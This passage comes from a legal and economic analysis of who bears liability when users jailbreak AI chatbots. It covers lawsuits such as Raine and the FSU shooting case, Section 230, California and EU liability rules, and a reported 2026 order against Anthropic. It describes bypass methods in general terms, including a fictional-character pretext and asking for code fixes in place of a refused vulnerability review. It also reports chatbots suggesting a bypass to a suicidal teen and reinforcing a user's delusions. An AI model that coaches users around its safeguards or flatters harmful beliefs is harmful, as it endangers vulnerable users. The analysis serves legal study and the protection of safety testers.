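If a jailbreak were hacking, OpenAI could in principle make the strange argument in *Raine* that a suicidal boy committed a federal offense by saying he was writing about a character. His parents would answer that ChatGPT had suggested that approach, so he had no reason to think it was unauthorized. A jury that believed them would probably hold the suggestion against OpenAI.

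On balance, making jailbreaks criminal would do more to reduce a provider's share of the fault than to relieve it of liability. It would make the most difference when an adult used a sophisticated attack, understood that the provider had forbidden it, and was the only person hurt. Even then, the provider would do better to rely on how hard the bypass was and how well the user understood the danger than on the jailbreak being a crime, because those facts bear directly on whether the product was defective and who was at fault.

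### How courts have handled related defenses

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading ruling on a chatbot maker's liability for a user's death. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used the Character.AI app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The company had argued that the app was a service, but McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that the judge treated it as a product because the alleged harms came from defects in its design. The judge applied that treatment only to claims about design defects, which Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) distinguishes from claims about "ideas or expression."

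Garcia blamed the app's ordinary design, so her theory did not depend on anyone bypassing a guardrail. A provider could distinguish her case from one in which a user defeated a working safeguard. But her distinction between design and content may also help plaintiffs after a jailbreak, because they can argue that they are suing over a weak filter, not over the words that got through it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

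Character Technologies also argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's speech. The judge let the company raise its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech. The judge ruled before any evidence was presented, so a later court could still find that the output is protected.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI separate harm to a user from harm to someone else with unusual clarity. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court, both alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions, including his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state case.

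Seeborg ruled in April 2026 that both lawsuits could go on at once. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports his reasoning that a design might fail to guard against violence toward others without failing in the same way to guard against self-harm. Daily Journal adds that a duty to warn depends on the specific risks the company knew about, which could differ between the two kinds of harm. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

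Reports of the Soelberg complaints describe a chatbot that agreed with its user too readily, not one that he tricked. Even without a jailbreak, his estate may face the wrongful-conduct defense because he killed his mother before his own death. The defense would not apply to his mother's estate, since she did nothing wrong.

In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued both OpenAI and the alleged gunman over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed her husband, Tiru Chabba, and one other person (*Complaint*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal (Fortune, 2026). If that is right, the model was not set to refuse those questions, so there was no guardrail to bypass.

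OpenAI's defense in the Florida State case therefore rests on duty and causation. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment, which Joshi says cannot protect its conduct. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends the company on causation, arguing that the gunman could easily have found the same information with an ordinary search and would not have given up if ChatGPT had refused.

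That argument is persuasive for basic facts about guns, but it would be weaker if a jailbroken model supplied something hard to find, such as a working plan tailored to the attacker's skills. A bypass can thus weaken the provider's defense on causation even while it strengthens the defense on fault. There is little point in blocking a freely available answer, and a provider that blocked one because it was unusually dangerous can less easily claim that the answer made no difference.

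OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the families in the Tumbler Ridge suits accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, and allege that public relations executives overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the authorities. OpenAI disputes this account of its decisions. Aiding and abetting normally requires knowing about the wrongdoing as well as helping with it, so these claims depend on what OpenAI's staff knew, not on whether the shooter got past a guardrail.

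State governments have begun to use jailbreaks as evidence against providers. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made false claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the attorneys general also call some of the company's guardrails easy to circumvent. On that theory, a user's bypass tends to show that the product was less safe than advertised, so it doesn't excuse the company. OpenAI could answer that it never promised unbeatable guardrails, and its published test results would support it.

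### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a discussion forum from most lawsuits over its members' posts. The National Law Review expects AI companies to invoke Section 230, but a chatbot's answer differs from a forum post because the company's own model wrote it. The statute does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

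A jailbreak somewhat strengthens the provider's argument for immunity under Section 230. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses this immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A provider could argue that the jailbreaker made the output unlawful, using a neutral tool. That is convincing if she pasted in a libelous letter and had the model correct its grammar. It fails if she asked a short question and the model supplied the dangerous details, because the harmful part then came from the provider's product, however clever her wording was.

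Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash claimed that a Snapchat feature displaying users' speed encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let their claim proceed because it concerned Snap's duty to design a safe product, not anything Snap had published for others. The boys' speeding did not give Snap immunity either.

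### California's ban on blaming the AI

California Civil Code § 1714.46, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. A defendant that developed, modified or used the system, such as the model's provider, may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law leaves the bypass defense almost untouched. It expressly preserves other defenses, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets the defendant present evidence of other people's fault. A provider may therefore still blame the user for the harm, though it may not blame the model. OpenAI's answer in *Raine* blames Adam's conduct, so that part of its defense would not be barred even if the law applied to a death before 2026.

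A provider might argue that a user's strange prompt caused the model to behave in a way that nobody could have predicted. This combines a permitted argument, that the prompt was unforeseeable, with a forbidden one, that the model acted on its own, and a court would have to separate them. Evidence about the user's wording and intentions should be admissible. An argument that language models are inherently unpredictable would come much closer to the forbidden one, and it might backfire, since a company that sells an unpredictable product can foresee that it will sometimes behave in unexpected ways.

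The law also affects case D, in which someone tricks an agent into opening another customer's records. Because the company running the agent has used AI, it cannot blame the agent for disclosing the records, but it can still blame the attacker. The customer whose records were opened would answer that the company gave the agent access to everyone's records and should have expected someone to try to trick it.

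### The new European rule

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is clearer on part of this question. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, so providers cannot argue that they only offer a service. It also forbids manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people.

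Under Article 13, a manufacturer is no less liable to the victim when a third party's act also helped cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability that makes the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. If a jailbreaker uses a defective model to injure a stranger, the stranger can recover full compensation from the provider, which may then try to recover a share from the jailbreaker under national law. In California, the same stranger might recover only part of her noneconomic losses from the provider.

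The 1985 directive that this one replaces also contained the rule on third parties, but lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software. The rule now plainly applies to AI systems.

An injured user gets less protection. Article 13 lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's fault contributed to the damage, so a user who jailbroke a model and then followed its dangerous advice could lose some or all of her claim. Her conduct also bears on whether the product was defective, because courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive's preamble, that includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Courts must also consider the needs of the people the product is meant for. A teenager's simple pretext is easier to treat as reasonably foreseeable use than an expert's attack.

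The victim still has to prove a defect, and a successful jailbreak does not prove one by itself. The preamble also states that information is not a product, so a provider could argue that a harmful answer is information, like bad advice in a book. The victim would reply that the defect lies in the software that should have withheld the answer, much as the claim in Garcia concerned the design of an app and not the ideas its characters expressed.

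The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, including death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim did not use for work. Someone who loses her savings to a fraud written by a jailbroken chatbot cannot recover the money under the directive. In case D, a customer could claim if an attacker made the agent delete her family photographs, but probably not if the attacker only read her records.

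## What each rule gives providers reason to build

A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to spend money on preventing it, so a rule about who pays also affects how much harm occurs. Hacking law can weaken the incentive to prevent harm, because a provider may decide that it can manage with weaker guardrails if the threat of prosecution deters some jailbreakers.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

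Economists usually judge accident law by whether it keeps the combined cost of accidents and precautions low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis, under which liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the least cost, known as the least-cost avoider. Often several parties can each reduce the harm, and if a rule exempts one of them entirely, that party has reason to take too little care. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI largely fits this traditional analysis, although some scholars think it is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules.

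The provider can help prevent a jailbreak by improving its guardrails, and the user can by not trying to bypass them. In case D, where someone tricks an agent into opening another customer's records, the company running the agent can also use code to check which records each user is allowed to open.

Writers disagree about which of these parties is the least-cost avoider. An article in Lawfare argues that it is the developer, which chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread their cost across its customers through prices. For violations of securities law, the Cato Institute instead picks the brokerage firm that uses a general-purpose model, because the firm has its own compliance team and knows its legal duties better than the model's developer does. Both can be right, because the answer depends on the harm. A brokerage can review its own advertisements, but a person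 planning a poisoning can't be expected to review his own prompts.

*Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, separates users' mistakes from their malice. Designing against mistakes is often efficient, because one change spares every user from having to take constant care. Preventing malice by design is often inefficient, because a user can easily refrain from it, while the designer faces an intelligent opponent who can study the finished product and adapt. On this view, the user should bear most of the liability for a deliberate jailbreak.

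The argument depends on someone catching the user, since a user who wants to do harm will not refrain just because refraining is easy. It also fits a finished product better than a hosted chatbot, whose provider can change its filters after a new jailbreak.

Many jailbreakers are hard to catch, and those who cause serious harm can seldom pay for it. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) analyzes this problem for products in general and concludes that manufacturers should not be liable if consumers can pay for all the harm they cause. If consumers cannot, and are otherwise alike, the best rule is "residual-manufacturer liability," under which the consumer pays first and the manufacturer covers the rest. Under this rule, if a fraudster used a jailbroken model to steal $1 million and had $50,000 left when caught, the provider would owe $950,000.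 Hay and Spier's 2003 working paper adds that when consumers cannot pay, making only them liable leads to careless use and inadequate safety features.

The case for consumer liability is weaker for jailbreaks than for most products. A driver who must pay for her accidents has a reason to buy a car with good brakes, so the manufacturer gains by selling one. A jailbreaker, by contrast, is looking for a model with poor guardrails. Residual liability also has a drawback, which Hay and Spier find is that it distorts how much of a product people buy when the consumers most likely to cause harm also value the product differently from others. For example, if a provider raises its price to cover damages, students might leave while fraudsters keep paying.

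### An invented example

A provider can choose among three levels of safeguards for its chatbot. The following figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Safeguards | Cost to the provider | Expected harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| Middle | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Strong | 25 | 6 | 31 |

The middle level is cheapest overall. Moving from weak to middle costs $9 million and prevents $28 million of harm, but moving from middle to strong costs another $15 million and prevents only $6 million more. Many American courts and scholars describe negligence using a similar comparison, known as the Learned Hand formula. Under that formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The provider would therefore be negligent if it stayed at the weak level, but not if it stopped at the middle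 level.

A provider that bears none of the harm considers only what the safeguards cost, so it picks weak ones. If it bears a share *s* of the harm, weak safeguards cost it 1 + 40*s* in total and middle ones cost it 10 + 12*s*. Middle safeguards cost it less when 28*s* is greater than 9, so it moves up from weak ones only if it bears more than about 32 percent of the harm.

A provider's share of the loss depends on how juries divide fault and on how many victims sue and win. In the California illustration, where the provider is assigned the same 20 percent of the fault as a bar, it owed up to $1.95 million of a $6 million loss, or 32.5 percent. That is barely above the threshold in this example, and the share would fall below it if even a few victims never learned that a chatbot was involved.

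Suppose that prosecutors begin charging jailbreakers and that this cuts the harm by a tenth at every level of safeguards. Moving from weak to middle then prevents $25.2 million of harm instead of $28 million, so the provider's threshold rises to about 36 percent. A provider that bears 34 percent of the harm would have chosen middle before the prosecutions but now chooses weak. The total cost rises from $22 million to $37 million, even though prosecution reduces the harm at each level.

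That happens only to a provider whose share lies between the two thresholds. For any other provider, prosecution helps modestly, lowering the total from 41 to 37 or from 22 to 20.8, before counting the cost of the prosecutions. The result also depends on the assumption that prosecution makes an equal cut at every level of safeguards. A stronger guardrail forces a jailbreaker to make more attempts, which leaves more evidence of who she is and what she intended. If prosecution therefore worked better alongside good safeguards, it could give the provider more reason to build them.

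### Four rules compared

The next table uses the same invented figures. It is based on the assumptions that victims recover everything the law allows and that only the law gives the provider a reason to prevent harm. The three cost columns show what the provider would pay at each level, in millions of dollars, including any damages.

| Rule | Weak | Middle | Strong | Provider's choice | Total cost to everyone |
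|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only users are liable | 1 | 10 | 25 | Weak | 41 |
| The provider is strictly liable | 41 | 22 | 31 | Middle | 22 |
| The provider is liable only below the middle level | 41 | 10 | 25 | Middle | 22 |
| Hacking law protects only middle or strong guardrails, and only users are liable for harm | 1 | 10 | 25 | Weak | 41 |

OpenAI's misuse defense in *Raine* would lead to the first rule if courts accepted it for every bypass. That rule puts the blame on the person who chose to do wrong, and it lets a provider sell a useful product without being liable for every customer's misuse. But it gives the provider no legal reason to spend the extra $9 million. Its supporters can reply that customers, investors and the press already punish unsafe products. If weak safeguards would cost the provider more than $9 million in lost business, it will choose the middle level without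 any lawsuit. That pressure is strongest when the harm is public and falls on customers, and weak when someone who isn't a customer loses his savings to a fraud and never learns which model wrote the messages.

A no-fault compensation fund could at least pay such victims. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares such funds with tort liability and with immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems. A fund can pay quickly because nobody has to prove fault, but it gives providers little reason to improve their guardrails unless providers with worse guardrails pay more into it.

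Strict liability makes the provider pay for all the harm, and a court does not need to decide which safeguards were reasonable. In the example, the provider still chooses middle safeguards, because paying $12 million in damages is cheaper than moving to strong ones. Critics worry that it might withdraw the product instead. Suppose the chatbot earns $15 million a year before safeguards and damages. Under strict liability, the provider would lose $7 million a year and shut it down. Under the third rule, it would earn $5 million and keep the chatbot running. If customers got $20 million of benefit beyond what they paid, a shutdown would destroy $13 million of value after subtracting all the harm and the cost of safeguards.

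The provider could raise its price instead, and customers who value the chatbot that much might pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a provider that sells access to its AI model to companies building their own products on it. Making the provider liable gives it a direct reason to spend more on safety, but it also reduces everyone's profits and so leaves less money to spend. Safety spending can therefore rise or fall. In one version of the paper's economic model, the provider passes the whole liability on through higher access fees, and safety spending does not change.

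Strict liability may also encourage over-refusal. A provider earns very little from answering a question about overdoses from someone who says she is a nurse, and it could face a large claim if she is not. If she is a nurse, most of the benefit goes to her and her patients, so a provider that pays for all the harm will refuse too often. The risk of losing customers by refusing too much may limit this, but customers cannot easily leave if every provider faces the same rule.

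The third rule, ordinary negligence, handles that problem better because a court can weigh the benefits of answering. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence partly for this reason in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose abstract appears in The ALI Adviser. Negligence also works better when fewer lawsuits succeed. If victims recover only a quarter of what the law allows, strict liability costs the provider $11 million with the weak option and $13 million with the middle option, so the provider picks the weak one. Under negligence, the middle option costs only $10 million, because the provider owes no damages once it meets the standard.

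A court has to find the right standard, though. If it wrongly demands strong safeguards, the provider keeps its middle-level safeguards and pays the damages, because that is cheaper than complying. If it accepts weak safeguards, the provider builds those and the total rises to $41 million. With these figures, a standard that is too lenient does far more harm than one that is too strict.

Courts could be too lenient if companies can satisfy them by pointing to their competitors' practices. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) answers that accepted practice must stand up to "logical scrutiny," so a company is not protected merely because the whole industry is careless. It would also limit the defense that a jailbreak broke the chain of causation. The developer would have to identify the user, prove the jailbreak and possibly show that it had sufficient safeguards, and the defense would cover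 only sophisticated attempts. These limits would keep a provider from building weak guardrails and then blaming the users who got past them.

*Operational Agency* (2026) similarly treats "brittle" safeguards as evidence of an unreasonable design if sturdier ones were feasible. It points out that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses that the Hand formula requires, which courts otherwise have to guess. Ramakrishnan warns, however, that developers who expect to be sued have less reason to investigate and disclose risks, although society depends heavily on them to discover those risks. A court could respond by treating a failure to test as negligence, as *Operational Agency* suggests for jailbreaks. That works for dangers that everyone knows to look for. For other dangers, Ramakrishnan wants government or neutral experts to have the power to investigate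 before anyone is hurt.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes settling the standard in advance. Developers that joined a private oversight scheme would get a safe harbor, which would protect them from tort claims over users' misuse as long as they met stated conditions. A milder version would presume that the developer took reasonable care and let the victim prove otherwise. Either would give companies more certainty than leaving the question to a jury. The safe harbor carries the greater risk of token compliance because, unlike the presumption, it would prevent a victim from challenging a developer that passed a poor audit.

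Under the fourth rule, the compromise among the three barrier rules, hacking law protects only guardrails of reasonable strength. Federal trade secret law offers a precedent, since it protects a secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Those measures need not be perfect. In *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over DuPont's unfinished chemical plant and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, held that DuPont did not have to put an expensive roof over the site to keep its protection.

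In the example, this rule fails by itself. The provider picks weak safeguards and gives up the right to have jailbreakers prosecuted or sued, because it does not pay for the harm they cause. It would move to middle safeguards only if that right were worth more than $9 million a year, which is unlikely when most jailbreakers cannot pay damages. A company guarding something valuable of its own, as OpenEvidence was with its system prompt, has more reason to want the right.

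Conditional protection pushes the provider slightly in the right direction when it already bears part of the harm. If prosecution is available only for guardrails at the middle level and above, and again cuts harm by a tenth, the share of harm the provider must bear before it chooses the middle level falls to about 31 percent. Protecting every guardrail raises that share to 36 percent.

Trade secret law is also a partial answer to the objection that a user cannot see how strong a guardrail is. The same definition applies to the federal crime of stealing trade secrets, so guilt already depends partly on the owner's precautions. But a person who steals a formula usually knows the company was hiding it, while a chatbot customer who rewords a refused question may reasonably think the refusal was a mistake.

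### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government responded to a reported jailbreak by acting against the provider. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled its staff working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch.

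Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards beforehand. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. The UK institute was already making progress toward one. Its red-team lead, Xander Davies, posted on June 9 that his team had extracted malicious answers to single questions within hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps with tools, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports.

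In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection. In a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had approved the launch.

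The complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable's restrictions. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and that they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

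The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed with a letter shortly after 5 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's demand for "an individually-validated license" before any export. Export law also treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign customers everywhere and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

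Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He invoked a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that, an export control expert told Reuters, the Commerce Department had never used. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use a hosted model remotely and never receive a copy. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department often tells companies privately that they need a license for particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

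The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports Sacks's claim that the administration then acted "reluctantly." In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness." A source close to the company told the outlet that officials had given no details of the problem and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

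### Whether Amazon had found a jailbreak

*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) summarizes the account of Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Fable refused to review some flawed software for security problems, but it supplied repairs when the researchers asked for those instead. The researchers then turned the answers into test scripts by hand. The model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could learn from the same answers.

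Moussouris concluded that this was normal defensive work. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote in a post quoted in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026). She argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the supposed flaw and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, partly because other models could do similar work. Sacks replied that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to see as minor.

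Anthropic later gave a fuller account, saying that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. It said the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which its filters block as a precaution.

Amazon's prompts got Fable to give answers that Anthropic had set it to refuse, so they were a jailbreak in the broad sense, even if the answers were harmless. Anthropic's own classification has a category for minor jailbreaks of this sort. The disagreement was about how severe the jailbreak was, and the government's order did not depend on resolving that.

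### The new filter and the return of the models

Anthropic's engineers met with officials almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those organizations. On June 30, he withdrew the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying the decision followed an evaluation of "diversion risks," the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

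By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of attempts. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to some future models and to tell it promptly about significant jailbreaks.

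The order did get a provider to build a new filter quickly, and the government withdrew the controls 18 days after the letter. But the filter may not have been worth building. If Anthropic is right that weaker models gave the same answers, blocking those answers in Fable did little to slow attackers, while programmers lost some useful help. It is also unclear whether the filter persuaded the government, because Fox Business reported that officials had not said which changes or assurances led them to lift the controls.

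Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak of Fable that had led to a harmful result, so under a liability rule a court would have had little or no damage to make it pay for. The order instead removed the product from every customer, including British hospitals and companies that, according to the member of Parliament Tom Tugendhat, lost access overnight. That is a severe penalty for a flaw of disputed importance. The government's best answer is that waiting for damage makes no sense when the danger is an attack on the banking system. No provider could pay for the losses from such an attack, so the threat of damages would be too weak an incentive to prevent one.

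Unlike damages, an order like this can follow from any reported bypass. Testers keep finding ways around guardrails, so a provider cannot remove the risk of a shutdown by spending more. It may do better to release less or tell the government less. Ben Murphy, a scholar at the Institute for Progress think tank, warned of both possibilities in June. Amazon's report came from friendly testers, and a provider that saw the result might hesitate to invite more such testers.

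Other pressures make the episode poor evidence for a general rule. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon after a dispute over military use of its models, and Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency wanted export controls before Fable came out. But Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the policy "volatile," and companies can plan for a strict rule more easily than for an unpredictable one.

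### The pause in November

Five months later, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models, which Amodei disclosed in an essay published on November 30. The pause was to last until the company could improve its misuse filters. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that "they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

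Amodei presents such steps as part of a "Race to the Top." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company can attract recruits and customers by acting responsibly, which pushes its competitors to copy it. Investors did not seem to mind the cost, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause.

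The pause weakens the claim that a provider will choose weak safeguards unless the law makes it pay. In the invented example, a provider that could gain more than $9 million a year from a good reputation would choose middle safeguards even if only users were liable. But Anthropic is unusually keen to be known for safety, and a rule has to work for companies that are less keen. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5. Both providers operate under much the same American liability law, so much of the difference must come from something else.

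Outsiders also cannot tell how much the fear of lawsuits contributed to the pause. Anthropic had recently experienced a government shutdown, and it had new public shareholders and its own beliefs about risk. Any of these could have led to the same decision.

Hay and Spier's results and those in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* do not settle the matter, because they are derived from assumptions rather than data on what companies spend. Measuring the effect of liability would require comparing similar providers' safeguards before and after a legal change that applied to only some of them. Europe's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, probably won't allow such a comparison, because the largest providers sell the same models in Europe and the United States. If they improve their guardrails for European customers, Americans will probably get the improvement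 too, and comparing the two markets would not show the effect.

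## Legal protection for people who test models in good faith

A court deciding whether a provider's guardrails were reasonable needs evidence of how well they work, and much of that evidence comes from people who try to bypass them. Some of these people work for the provider or test the model at its invitation. Others are academics, journalists or hobbyists who sign up like any other customer.

A tester's prompt can match an attacker's word for word. Suppose a professor and a fraudster use the same prompt to trick a chatbot into writing a convincing fake message from a bank. The professor then reports the problem, while the fraudster sends the message to victims. When the prompts arrive, the provider cannot know what either person will do next.

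Hacking law does not distinguish them well either, because *Van Buren* left little room to consider motive when deciding whether access is authorized. Permission would help the professor more, since a provider can make her test lawful under the CFAA by agreeing to it in advance.

If someone tests a model without permission, the provider might sue her for hacking, circumvention or breach of contract, and a prosecutor might charge her with a crime. The provider might also close her account without going to court, which can end her other research if it depends on the same model.

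### How strong the evidence of deterrence is

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines whether eight kinds of attack on machine learning systems violate the CFAA. Its example is a paying customer of an image-recognition service with terms of use like Google's. At the time, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking such terms could be a crime. If it could, a researcher who copied a model by sending it many queries might be guilty, but if the law required her to get past a technological barrier, she probably was not.

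The attack most like a jailbreak was evasion, which means altering an input so that the system gives the answer the attacker wants. Researchers had evaded Cylance, an antivirus product, by adding harmless code from an online gaming repository to ransomware. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought evasion was unlikely to violate the CFAA on either reading.

"Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research," published in 2020, predicted that the Supreme Court would read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in *Van Buren*, and in 2021 it did. But the decision did not settle how the law applies to chatbots, and Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar were more worried about liability when they analyzed prompt injection in 2024. The 2020 paper had considered a hypothetical image service with no guardrails to bypass.

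Their view of the damage offense, § 1030(a)(5)(A), moved in the researcher's favor. In 2020 they thought that making a model do a job its creator did not intend, such as getting an image classifier to count squares, would violate it, and that reasoning could cover many jailbreaks. By 2024 they considered the offense a poor fit for prompts that only obtain information.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also argued that broad terms of use don't stop attackers, who ignore them, but may lead honest researchers to abandon a study or keep quiet about the results. This is plausible, but they offered no survey or other data on how often it happens.

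Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, drawing on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who test AI models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. They report that many researchers wait for someone else to go first and then stay close to what that person did. Uncertainty also gives researchers a reason to choose milder subjects, such as a model's text instead of its images. Cautious researchers may share findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder for others to reproduce.

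Longpre and colleagues call this an imperfect sample because everyone in it had chosen to do safety research. It leaves out people who gave up, so it may understate the problem. But many of the participants were arguing for legal protection, and Longpre and colleagues did not count how many studies had been dropped.

Their evidence on closed accounts is more concrete. They know of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withhold most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In the one example they describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem." Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The lost fees soon added up to hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. A tester who gets back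 in after such a ban may have moved from case A to case B, where the provider's hacking claim is much stronger.

Longpre and colleagues cite few examples of legal action over AI testing. Midjourney's terms warned users who knowingly infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence, but it did so while trying to get the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed. The lawsuits against researchers that Longpre and colleagues cite come from conventional computer security. They also cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they feared a lawsuit, but that evidence concerns social media research, not AI testing.

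This is good evidence that providers have suspended honest testers, but weaker evidence that fear of a lawsuit or prosecution stops many of them from testing.

### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to give researchers two safe harbors, because a company that promises not to sue researchers can still close their accounts.

Under the legal promise, the company would not threaten or bring legal action over good-faith research. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of use that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that she had acted in good faith.

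Longpre and colleagues say that this promise covers civil but not criminal liability, since a company cannot bind a prosecutor. But it could still help a defendant charged under § 1030(a)(2). The prosecutor would have to prove that the access was unauthorized, which would be difficult if the computer's owner had publicly said it was authorized. The statement would not help with crimes that do not depend on the owner's permission.

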